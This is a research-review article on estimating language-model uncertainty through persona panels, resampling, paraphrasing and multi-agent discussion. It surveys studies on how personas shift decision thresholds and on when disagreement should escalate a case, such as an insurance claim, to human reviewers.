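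Althoubi also found that, in a formula combining six signs of confidence for Qwen3 8B, a higher probability for the final answer counted in favour of correctness with reasoning off but against it with reasoning on. The larger version did not show this reversal. Weighting votes by such signals did not significantly improve on a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, mainly because the weights changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases.

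## What persona prompts add to resampling

Persona prompts vary the instructions, so they may produce disagreement on cases where resampling produces none. But all the answers still come from one model with the same knowledge. If the model never learned that a certain drug treats asthma, no persona will supply that fact, and a physician persona can't recover what was on a page missing from the medical file.

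People can improve an estimate by reconsidering it from another perspective. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events. Some participants then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Averaging their two estimates reduced the error more than it did for participants who just guessed twice. The instruction didn't suggest whether the second guess should be earlier or later, whereas a prompt to act as a fraud investigator pushes the answer in one direction. A changed answer under that prompt is therefore weaker evidence of uncertainty.

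### What a persona changes

A persona can change which considerations the model raises, how much evidence it requires for a verdict, or only the wording of its answer.

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, had three open models decide which of two stories was more similar to a third. They wrote 31 personas, ranging from a feminist literary critic to a taxi driver. The critic was right 63.6% of the time and the best persona, a tour guide, 67.7%. The researchers then collected words typical of the two gender-focused personas and looked for them in the answers of the other professional personas. Answers that mentioned "gender roles" were right 42% of the time, compared with 66% for the rest. Only 571 answers contained the phrase, which the stories may have prompted, and the overall correlation was tiny. Still,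 it seems plausible that a role that draws the model towards one theme can lead it away from the answer in the key. Upravitelev and colleagues add that such a reading may be valid even though the key leaves it out, in which case disagreement between personas does not point to an error.

Changing only how much evidence the model requires has a different effect. Suppose the insurer's model rates the link between the infection and the asthma on a scale from 0 to 10. It denies the claim at 4 or above under the adjuster prompt and at 7 or above under the physician prompt. The answers then differ for claims rated from 4 to just below 7 and match for all others. If the model misreads the file and rates an unrelated infection at 9, it denies the claim under both prompts. Personas that only move the threshold can therefore help identify borderline cases but not misreadings.

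*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with personas moving a model's decision threshold. Five medical models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The prompts differed only in one sentence, which assigned a role such as emergency physician, emergency nurse or helpful assistant. Compared with no persona, the two medical roles raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points on 1,466 cases from an emergency department, but lowered it by roughly 10 points on 201 routine cases.

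Greater medical skill should have improved results on both urgent and routine cases, but only the urgent results improved. A lower threshold for the emergency label would explain this, because it corrects missed emergencies among urgent cases but creates false alarms among routine ones. The medical roles did make the models choose that label more often, by up to 21 points. A panel's most common answer therefore depends on its mix of roles. Replacing the insurer's fraud investigator with a second consumer advocate could change a three-to-two vote for denial into a three-to-two vote for approval.

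A role's name does not reliably indicate how readily the model will choose a given label under that prompt. Abdullahi and colleagues also tried a "bold" and a "cautious" emergency physician. In the largest model, the cautious version chose the emergency label slightly more often than the bold one (72% of cases compared with 69%), but in another model it did so slightly less often (85% compared with 87%). An insurer that adds a "strict adjuster" to its panel should therefore check whether the model denies more claims under that prompt.

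*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which specialist roles changed GPT-5's language but not its decisions about cancer treatment. When repeated samples from the plain prompt all give the same answer, a panel of such roles would give that answer too, so its agreement would add no information.

### Where a split comes from

A vote of three to two can mean that the model wavers under every persona, or that each persona produces a firm answer and the answers differ. Suppose the insurer runs each persona many times. The entropy of all the answers together then has two parts:

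$$H(Y)=\sum_k w_k\,H(Y\mid k)+I(Y;K).$$

Here *Y* is the answer, *K* is the persona, and *w*ₖ is the share of runs that use persona *k*. The sum is the average entropy within personas. The last term, mutual information, measures how much knowing the persona reduces uncertainty about the answer. All terms are in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

The table shows three panels of five personas. In each panel, 60% of all answers are "approve", which gives a total entropy of 0.97 bits.

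| Chance of "approve" under each persona | Total entropy | Within personas | Between personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1, 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

If every persona's answers vary between samples, the roles make no difference, and resampling under any one of them would have revealed the same doubt with less compute. But if three personas always approve and two always deny, resampling under a single role shows perfect agreement. If the plain prompt behaves like one of these roles, only the panel reveals that the decision depends on the point of view.

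A panel can thus add the disagreement between personas to what resampling measures. This disagreement is useful for escalation only if it is larger on doubtful claims than on clear ones. Since the investigator and advocate prompts may disagree even on routine claims, the insurer should compare its level on a claim with the levels on audited claims rather than with zero.

One run per persona cannot separate the two parts, because the calculated entropy within each persona is always zero and all the disagreement appears to come from the roles. Two runs per persona are hardly better. If the model approves with probability 0.6 under all five personas, two runs of the same persona differ 48% of the time, so the calculated entropy within personas averages 0.48 bits. The ten answers together average 0.89 bits, so the remaining 0.41 bits seem to come from the roles, although the roles have no effect.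 Ten runs per persona reduce this error to about 0.06 bits, but the insurer has to pay for 50 runs per claim.

A safeguard that takes less compute is to shuffle the persona labels among the answers and repeat the calculation many times. If the real labels don't give a clearly higher value than the shuffled ones, the split isn't evidence that the roles differ.

### Thirty-one personas and about two votes

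Upravitelev and colleagues ran each of their 31 personas ten times on each of 200 items, at a temperature of 1. On average, a persona gave its own most common answer 82% of the time, so the model's answers varied considerably even when the persona stayed the same.

The models were more accurate on items they answered more consistently. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was between 0.37 and 0.52 in the individual models. For all three models together, the paper reports 0.53 in one analysis and 0.61 in another. The models' numerical confidence ratings barely predicted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.10. But the runs behind each consistency score used the same persona and differed only through random sampling, so the result is good evidence for resampling under one persona, not for comparing different personas. More consistent personas were not reliably more accurate either.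 Within each model, the correlation across personas was 0.21 or less and not statistically significant.

To compare the personas themselves, the researchers took each one's most common answer over its ten runs, which removes much of the random variation. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

| Answers compared | Alpha |
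|---|---|
| 31 personas on Qwen3 14B | 0.73 |
| 31 personas on Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 |
| 31 personas on gpt-oss-20b | 0.49 |
| All 93 combinations of persona and model | 0.42 |

On two of the three models, the personas' answers mostly agreed once random variation was reduced. Mixing the models lowered agreement much further, so in this experiment switching models changed the answers more than switching personas did. Part of that drop may be due to mistakes by gpt-oss-20b, which was right only 57% of the time.

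Eighteen of the personas were practitioners, such as a psychologist or a fact checker, and thirteen were lay people, such as a nurse or a pirate. The errors of two practitioners had an average correlation of 0.388, and those of two lay personas 0.461. The formula for overlapping votes, which Kohli applied to nine different models, gives

$$\frac{18}{1+17\times 0.388}\approx 2.4,\qquad \frac{13}{1+12\times 0.461}\approx 2.0.$$

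Eighteen practitioners are thus worth about 2.4 independent voters, and thirteen lay personas about 2.0. These figures are approximate because the formula treats all pairs as equally correlated and describes how much averaging reduces random error, which is related to the accuracy of a majority vote but not identical to it. Adding more personas of the same kind would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent practitioners (1/0.388) or 2.2 independent lay personas (1/0.461).

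Practitioner personas were individually slightly less accurate than lay personas, but a majority of them was right on 76.0% of the items, compared with 75.3% for lay personas. Upravitelev and colleagues attribute this to practitioners' errors being less correlated. But the difference is only between one and two items out of 200.

It is also unclear how much of the diversity came from the roles. Two answers from the same persona often differ at a temperature of 1, and the experiment has no panel of samples without personas for comparison. The personas may not explain the gains from voting either. On Qwen3 14B, a single persona was right 69.1% of the time and the majority of 31 was right 74.3% of the time, but a majority of 31 samples without personas might have done as well.

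Selecting the best personas made little difference on new items. An exhaustive search found a group of eight that reached 82.0% on the 200 items used for the selection. On 400 new items, the group reached 70.5%, practically the same as the 70.25% for all 31 personas. An insurer that picks personas by their results on a few hundred audited claims may also see little gain on new claims.

### A persona that hides disagreement

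Because a persona can move the threshold far, it can also make a model agree with itself more often. Bai and colleagues showed this with a simulated spine surgery department, in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of a spinal cord disease of the neck and one of them, the chair, made the decision. Every run used the same reports on each case and its risks, and only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed. The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one, and the department decided each case three times under each version.

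| Chair's persona | Rulings to operate now | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

The rise in agreement from 50% to 85% under the autocratic chair is weak evidence that the system became more reliable, though an insurer's reviewer would probably interpret it that way. The chair chose to operate now in 56 of 60 runs. Random choices in those proportions would make all three runs of a case match with probability (56/60)³ + (4/60)³, or 81%, which is only 4 points below the observed agreement. Without a persona, agreement was 25 points above its chance level. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, did not rise under any persona. But kappa is unstable when one ruling dominates,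 and there were only 20 cases, so the comparison with chance levels is more direct evidence.

If the hospital escalated every case on which the three runs differed, it would send a surgeon half of the cases when the prompt had no persona, but only 15% when the prompt included an autocratic chair. The difference would come from the prompt, since the evidence on the patients had not changed.

The same roles create disagreement when combined in one panel. An autocratic chair ruled to operate now in 93% of runs and an avoidant chair in 2%, so a panel of these two would split on at least 91% of comparisons and escalate almost all cases. Either role used alone would escalate very few. Neither escalation rate measures how doubtful the cases are.

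The personas mainly changed the chair's threshold for operating now, without greatly changing which cases it was more likely to operate on. Without a persona, the chair expected eventual surgery in every ruling. The avoidant chair did so in 88% of its rulings, but mostly ordered more tests first. The autocratic chair and the chair without a persona operated more often on broadly the same cases (rank correlation 0.65). The prompts spelled out each persona as rules of conduct. When they described only character traits, the autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect on the decision to operate now, and the avoidant persona kept 76%.

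One case shows that repeated runs can agree while overlooking a possible diagnosis. A 75-year-old man had worsening gait and balance, and his scans suggested both excess fluid in the brain and a compressed spinal cord. Without a persona, the chair chose surgery in one run, conservative care in another and further tests in the third. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation all three times and never mentioned the fluid. According to the published report, the man's doctors performed that operation, but his gait continued to deteriorate over the following year, and he then received a shunt to drain the fluid. Across the four versions of the chair, the 12 rulings have an entropy of 1.55 bits, about 60% of which comes from differences between the versions. Using only three runs per version inflates that share, and the three runs without a persona were enough on their own to show that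 the case needed attention.

Bai and colleagues do not count the published treatment as the correct answer, because it was one team's choice. Their experiment therefore shows how personas affect agreement, not which persona makes better decisions. The effects held with reworded prompts and when a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the chair and deputy.

### The role and the format of the prompt

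Two persona prompts can produce different answers for reasons other than the role, such as their length, the order of their instructions, or whether they ask for an explanation. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) varied such details while keeping the persona fixed. They gave five open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 personas. They tested each persona in 48 settings, combining four ways of stating the persona, four ways of presenting the question, and three temperatures.

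Question format destabilized the results most, more than temperature did, and formats that asked for an explanation were the least stable. The kind of persona, such as an occupation, a religion or an age group, made little difference to stability. The ranking of the personas changed between stable and unstable settings, so the best role on these questions in one format was not the best in another.

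For each persona, Guerra-Solano and Li also compared the questions it answered correctly in all 48 settings with those it answered correctly in at least one. For Qwen2.5 14B, the overlap was only 47%. Even a small chance of error in each setting can produce an overlap this low. If a model had an independent 98.5% chance of answering a question correctly in each setting, it would get the question right in all 48 only 48% of the time. The low overlap therefore doesn't mean that half of the answers changed from one setting to the next, but it does make a single run per persona a poor basis for calling one role better than another.

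These models are small by current standards, and larger ones were mostly more stable. Panel design can also avoid much of the problem. Abdullahi and colleagues changed only the sentence that names the role and kept the task instructions, patient file and sampling settings fixed. The insurer can do the same, and can also word each role in two or three ways. If the answers under "You are a physician" and "You are a doctor" differ as often as the answers under the physician and adjuster prompts, the disagreement comes from the wording.

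### Rephrasing the question

If small changes in wording can change an answer, an organisation may not need persona prompts. It can instead reword the question, which varies the prompt without favouring one side.

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which resampling would have missed the error. Asked whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, GPT-3 wrongly answered "No" with a probability of 92%, so nearly all samples from the original wording would have agreed. Four paraphrases of the question produced two "Yes" and two "No" answers, which gave a confidence score of 0.5.

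Their method collects answers to several altered prompts and measures how similar each is to the answer to the original prompt,

$$c=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where *y*₀ is the original answer, *yᵢ* is the answer to an altered prompt, and *s* is their similarity. The weight *wᵢ* is higher when the altered prompt is closer to the original, so that a bad paraphrase counts for less. They tested five models of the time, including GPT-4, with three kinds of change: paraphrases, meaningless extra characters, and new system messages such as "You are a friendly assistant". The last of these is a persona of a very thin kind.

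The expected calibration error fell by about half on average. For GPT-3 in summarization, it fell from 0.393 to 0.214. Of the three kinds of prompt change, paraphrasing did best in more than half of the comparisons, and the benefit levelled off at around five altered prompts. But calibration can improve without changing the ranking of cases by confidence, and Gao and colleagues found that raising the temperature alone also improved calibration.

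A later benchmark, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), compared how well 24 methods rank answers on four models. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three sets of open-ended questions. The rephrasing column gives results for the benchmark's version of Gao and colleagues' method, which uses the original question and four rewordings of it.

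| Model | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.779 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.779 | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.769 |
| Average | 0.761 | 0.783 | 0.776 |

SelfCheckGPT is the fairer comparison, because it also measures how well other answers support the main one, but it draws them all from the original question. On average it did slightly better than rephrasing, but rephrasing did better for GPT-5-mini, the model on which both resampling methods did worst. This would fit the idea that changing the prompt helps most when a model's samples agree too often, but one model is not much evidence for it.

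The same benchmark includes a method in which five agents with specific roles and five general ones deliberate before settling on an answer. The roles are different ways of approaching the question, such as reasoning step by step or recalling relevant knowledge, and don't represent opposing interests. The method had an average AUROC of 0.787, only 0.004 higher than SelfCheckGPT, and needed much more computation. Wang and Zhang suspect that agents with a minority answer give way to the majority during the discussion. A simpler method, which asks the model to divide its confidence among several possible answers and averages the result over repeated samples, had an AUROC of 0.825.

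### Different questions about the same fact

Rewording leaves the question itself unchanged. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, went further and asked different questions that required the same piece of knowledge. In their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, five copies of one model each answer a different question, then talk in pairs and may revise their answers to the original one. An agent that changes its answer often receives less weight. If the discussion lasts *R* rounds and agent *j* changes its answer in *rⱼ* of them, its weight is

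$$w_j=\frac{R-r_j+1}{\sum_i (R-r_i+1)}.$$

Suppose that after four rounds, four agents answer "yes" without ever changing their answer, and a fifth answers "no" after changing its answer three times. The first four each get a weight of 5/22, and the fifth gets 2/22. Compared with equal weighting, this lowers the share of "no" from 20% to 9% and the entropy from 0.72 to 0.44 bits.

On five sets of factual questions combined, the AUROC was 0.833 for Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 0.792 for semantic entropy with five samples. For Llama 3 70B it was 0.713 compared with 0.694. The researchers also tested simpler ways of varying the prompt:

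| Method | Claude: coverage | Claude: selective risk | Llama: coverage | Llama: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question five times | 87% | 18% | 97% | 21% |
| Five paraphrases | 85% | 19% | 92% | 18% |
| Five different questions | 66% | 14% | 88% | 19% |
| Five different questions with discussion | 78% | 12% | 92% | 16% |

For Claude, paraphrasing was slightly worse than resampling on both coverage and risk. Asking different questions lowered the risk but left a third of the questions unanswered. For Llama, paraphrasing had lower risk than resampling but also lower coverage, so these two results don't show which method ranked the answers better. For both models, adding discussion to the different questions raised coverage and lowered risk.

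That result seems to conflict with Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, in which, after copies of a model read each other's answers, their answers lost most of their spread but kept their shared error. Those copies had all answered the same question, whereas each agent in Feng and colleagues' method brings an answer to a different question, which may draw out information that the original wording did not. In the cases where all agents ended with the right answer, 19% of the first-round answers had been wrong, so the knowledge was apparently in the model but did not always appear in its answers.

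Discussion can still produce false agreement. On 50 sampled questions to which the model did not know the answer, the agents failed to agree 36% of the time, settled on "I don't know" 54% of the time, and agreed on a wrong answer 10% of the time. An insurer would get no flag for those wrong answers. The method also needs several times as many model calls as resampling, and both tested models are old.

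None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a change in viewpoint. The insurer could test it on audited claims with three checks of 50 runs each: the plain prompt 50 times, five neutral paraphrases ten times each, and five personas ten times each. If disagreement between personas is no better at ranking wrong decisions above correct ones than disagreement between paraphrases, the roles only add cost and a bias towards the interests they represent. Wawer and Chudziak did compare their five-moderator panel with one that lacked distinct perspectives, but they measured success by human disagreement, not errors.

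## Disagreement on questions without one right answer

A split vote on a contested case like the asthma claim does not show that the model made a mistake. The split may still be worth reviewing, but who should review it and what they should do depend on why the answers differ.

### Four sources of a split

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions on which people disagree and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement. Some questions have no known answer, such as whether parallel universes exist. Others leave out necessary context, such as whether it is proper to give gifts with both hands, which depends on the country. Others are moral dilemmas on which people would still disagree if they had more facts, such as whether to perform a medical procedure that would leave one patient paraplegic but save four others from paraplegia.

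The insurer's claims can split for similar reasons:

| Source of the split | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The file lists montelukast, and the model does not reliably recall that doctors prescribe it for asthma | A drug reference or a better model |
| Ambiguous question | The policy excludes conditions that existed at purchase, but does not say whether this covers a new infection that an old condition made worse | A clearer clause |
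| Missing context | The doctor's letter does not say whether the customer could have travelled if she had not had asthma | A call to the doctor |
| Conflicting values | Everyone agrees on the facts and the wording, but some would give the customer the benefit of the doubt and others would protect the premiums of other customers | A decision by someone with the authority to set the priority |

Real cases often mix these. The asthma claim involves at least an unclear clause and a conflict of values, and a fuller letter might also help. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among annotators, considers variation in the task, the data and the annotators, and describes the task as an underexplored source of disagreement.

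The situation in any row of the table can produce a three-to-two vote. More samples would give a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't show its cause, because a vote shows only how many answers were on each side.

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into a reducible (epistemic) part, which more data or a better model would remove, and an irreducible (aleatoric) part, which would remain. The common formula for a panel uses the same entropy split as for personas, treating differences between members as reducible and uncertainty within each member as irreducible. Suppose three personas always approve a claim and two always deny it because they weigh the customer's interests differently. The formula counts all of this uncertainty as reducible, although a better model would not remove it. If instead the doctor's letter omits a crucial fact and every persona approves the claim half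 the time, the formula counts the uncertainty as irreducible, although calling the doctor might remove it.

Wawer and Chudziak object that this formula uses only the decisions, not the reasons for them. In their view, a conflict of values is irreducible in a different sense than randomness is, because it ends only when someone specifies which values take priority.

### Comparing reasons as well as verdicts

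Their method therefore compares what the personas write. Each of the five moderator personas interprets a comment, lists the relevant considerations, weighs the values at stake, and decides whether to keep or remove it. An embedding model then converts each justification into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. With *eᵢ* for the vector of persona *i*, the similarity of the reasons is the average cosine over the ten pairs of personas:

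$$S=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}.$$

The reasons count as similar if *S* is at least 0.72, a threshold that Wawer and Chudziak chose using 200 separate comments. The verdicts count as agreeing if at least four of the five match. Together, the two conditions define four states. The last column shows how much the human ratings of the comments varied, on a scale from 0 to 1.

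| Reasons | Verdicts | Proposed interpretation | Comments | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | Clear case | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Agree | Verdict holds from several viewpoints | 197 | 0.34 |
| Different | Split | Ambiguity, missing context or noise | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | Conflict of values | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed much more about comments that split the panel. But they also disagreed considerably more about the supposedly clear cases than about cases on which the personas agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 clear cases, though both earlier versions of the study found the same order. A system that automates the clear cases would therefore automate some of the more contested comments.

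Human disagreement was higher when the reasons were similar, whether the verdicts agreed or split. This is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, that greater difference between the reasons predicts more human disagreement. Both can be true only if greater difference goes with more disagreement among comments on the same side of the 0.72 threshold.

An example in *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, an early account of the method by Wawer and Chudziak, shows how difficult it is to identify a conflict of values. The paper prints five personas' justifications for removing or keeping the comment "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." The personas concerned with harm and community norms would remove it, and the other three would keep it. The similarity of their reasons is 0.78, high enough to place the comment in the state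 associated with conflicting values. Yet the personas interpret the comment differently. The harm persona reads "these people" as a dehumanized group, while the context persona reads the comment as a political grievance and not an attack on anyone's identity.

The earlier messages in the conversation might also reveal who "these people" are. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that missing context could explain the split, and that a model's justification may have little to do with how it reached its decision. They present the four states as a way to find cases for review and do not claim to diagnose why people disagree.

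### Predicting which comments divide people

The main test measures how well the method finds the quarter of the 1,000 comments with the most human disagreement. Besides AUROC, it reports F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged comments that belong to the target group, and recall is the share of the target group that the method flags. F1 is their harmonic mean. If the method flags *f* comments, *h* of which are among the 250 in the target group, then

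$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2h}{f+250}.$$

Flagging every comment would give a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40. The results below use GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model.

| Score | Model runs per comment | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Reasons and verdicts combined | 5 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Difference between reasons only | 5 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
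| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of the panel's vote | 5 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Agreement rate among samples | 10 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The supervised classifier learned from 200 further comments with human ratings, using features such as the panel's vote, the similarity of its reasons and its stated confidence. The combined method ranked comments about equally well without training on those ratings, although choosing its threshold did require ratings.

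With 250 comments in the target group and 750 outside it, an AUROC near 0.7 has a margin of error of about ±0.04. The combined method's lead over resampling, 0.72 to 0.64, is therefore probably real. The panel's vote alone led resampling by only 0.02, which could be chance, though it needed half as many runs. An organisation that collects the personas' verdicts but ignores their reasons would gain little here except fewer runs.

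The F1 of the combined method fell from 0.59 to 0.50 when all five personas received the same prompt. Removing only the harm persona lowered it to 0.53, and adding two more personas raised it to 0.60. With the original five prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.57 and MiniMax M3 scored 0.58. These results are the best evidence so far that different viewpoints can reveal something that resampling misses, at least when the aim is to predict human disagreement.

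The comparison does not rule out other explanations. Five answers to one prompt are likely to resemble each other more than answers to five different prompts, so a similarity threshold tuned on the mixed panel may work poorly for the identical one. The study also did not include a panel of neutral paraphrases. Wawer and Chudziak did not measure how much the results vary between runs. All the comments are in English and come from one public corpus that the models may have seen in training.

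All these scores concern disagreement among annotators, not errors by the model, and no professional moderators took part.

### Which splits reach a reviewer

The number of comments that reach a reviewer depends on which states trigger escalation, and the three versions of the study handle this differently.

*When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, a workshop poster, sends every split verdict to a human. It reports on 600 comments and uses DeepSeek-V3 for all five personas. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, send a split to a human only if the reasons are similar. If the reasons differ, the system first looks for more context or runs another round of deliberation. They allow exceptions, such as sending every high-risk case to a human.

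| Version | Splits with similar reasons | Their mean human disagreement | Splits with different reasons | Their mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* | 85 of 600 | 0.81 | 361 of 600 | 0.76 |
| *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* | 76 of 600 | 0.78 | 382 of 600 | 0.75 |
| *Knowing When to Escalate* | 127 of 1,000 | 0.81 | 635 of 1,000 | 0.73 |

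In the poster, the gap between the two kinds of split was not statistically significant, and the poster concludes that the four states form only two groups, agreement and disagreement. That weakens the case for treating the two kinds of split differently, though a conflict of values and a missing fact could divide annotators to the same degree and still need different responses.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* reports that its "category-based escalation" found 84.5% of the 200 comments (a third of the total) with the most human disagreement, with a precision of 40%. That is 169 comments. Only 76 comments had split verdicts with similar reasons, so the reported score must also include split verdicts with different reasons, which the paper's own rule does not send straight to a human.

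The latest version describes splits with similar reasons as the cases that need human judgment, but does not specify which comments its F1 counts as flagged. The choice makes a sixfold difference to the workload:

| Comments sent to a reviewer | Number | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split verdicts with similar reasons | 127 | 100% | 51% | 0.67 |
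| All split verdicts | 762 | 33% | 100% | 0.49 |

At one minute per comment, reviewers would need about two hours for the smaller group and almost thirteen for the larger one. The reported F1 of 0.59 rules out the larger group, because even if it contained all 250 target comments, its F1 would be only 0.49. The method can reach that reported score only if it flags between roughly 105 and 600 comments.

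The smaller group could produce that score only if about 111 of its 127 comments (87%) were in the target quarter, compared with at most 22% of the splits with different reasons. Such a large difference would be surprising, because average human disagreement in the two groups differs by only 0.08. The published flag may instead follow a finer score. Wawer and Chudziak report a correlation of 0.52 with human disagreement among the 127 comments alone, which requires a score that varies within that group. An organisation that wants to copy the method should therefore set its own escalation rule and measure the workload before relying on the published F1.

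Sending only the 127 comments to reviewers would also miss at least 123 of the 250 comments in the most contested quarter. If a person has to find more context for the other 635 splits, that work still takes time, even if it isn't counted as review.

### How well models reproduce human disagreement

A model can correctly predict the answer most people would give without correctly predicting how many would disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of predicting how annotators would divide over hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. One was to ask the model what share of annotators would answer yes. The other was to ask it ten times for the most likely human label and use the frequencies of its answers as the prediction.

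If a share *p* of annotators says yes, the variance of their labels is

$$\sigma^2=p(1-p),$$

which is 0 when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. Ni and colleagues correlated this variance with the variance implied by the model's prediction. Asking directly for the share gave the higher correlation in 95% of their comparisons, while sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

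For example, if 60% of annotators call a comment hateful, a model that correctly predicts the majority label may answer "hateful" in all ten samples. Its answers then have zero variance, while the variance of the annotators' labels is 0.24. If the majority label counts as correct, the model's full confidence is also perfectly calibrated. So a well-calibrated model can fail to show that 40% of annotators disagree, and better calibration would not help the insurer find contested claims.

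Asking models directly about human disagreement worked better than sampling their answers, but still not well. Without examples in the prompt, the average correlation for models that reasoned before answering was about 0.37 on hate speech and between 0.14 and 0.18 on chatbot preferences. A much smaller language model trained on thousands of human ratings reached 0.55 on hate speech but only 0.02 on chatbot preferences. Wawer and Chudziak tested stated confidence but did not ask models directly how people would divide. Testing this would be useful because a direct question needs one run instead of five.

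Ni and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers made models worse at predicting how human answers would split on the items where people were most divided. On those items, models with this training were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Ordinary models generally improved when told to reason first, so reasoning was probably not the cause. In a manual review of 40 items where the two types of model's predictions differed, those of the trained models were mostly based on the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way, while those of the ordinary models took people's backgrounds into account. The trained models belonged to the DeepSeek-R1 series, released in early 2025, and later models may behave differently.

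The length of a model's reasoning might indicate difficulty that isn't apparent from its answer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote more on the content moderation choices that people found difficult, and suggested using length to select cases for human review. The paper studied only one moderation task.

Models also choose a side more often when they judge arguments than when they answer a question themselves. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions with two defensible answers. When asked for their own answer, with "debatable" as an option, the models often chose "debatable". When asked to compare two short arguments, one for each side, they chose a tie far less often. GPT-4o's share of neutral answers fell by 79 percentage points on controversial questions and by 24 points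 on ambiguous inferences from short stories.

Some of this drop may have occurred because one argument was better written than the other. But on tasks with known human answers, the judges that took sides more consistently were also further from the distribution of those answers. In debates between two copies of a model, the share of ties depended mainly on which model judged them. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8–11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%, whichever model wrote the arguments.

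An insurer whose prompt allows only "approve" and "deny" gives the model no way to report that a claim is contested. When GPT-4o was asked open questions without a neutral option, it usually picked a side. The insurer can easily add "experienced adjusters would disagree" as a third answer, but it should check on real claims how often the model uses it. Radharapu and colleagues caution that some disputed questions still need a definite answer. For example, alcohol laws differ between countries, but a model deployed in one country may need to state that country's law.

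*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models a choice of two opposing answers and an uncertain one. Models were less certain on questions where three human annotators agreed less. Most differences between a model and an annotator arose because the model didn't commit to a side, and few because the two took opposite sides. This suggests that models can identify contested questions, at least when the format allows an uncertain answer.

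Comparing different models may still understate disagreement among people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the items in a public dataset. It also cites earlier findings that human annotators disagree more than models do.

### Unclear rules and different readers

More favourable evidence comes from tasks in which people and models apply a written rule. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Thirteen models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers used the same codebooks (written instructions for labelling). Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other.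 The models also disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided the students.

The students were the authors. They wrote the main codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, so the instructions may suit language models, but they got the same main results with three original codebooks.

Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote an unclear codebook, after which agreement rose both among people and between people and capable models. Rewriting can therefore help test for unclear wording, one of the four sources of disagreement. If the insurer clarifies its exclusion clause and the panel stops splitting, the wording was probably part of the problem. Similarly, adding a missing record can test for missing context. This approach works less well for values, because an instruction to favour the customer will remove a split without showing that the original disagreement was about values.

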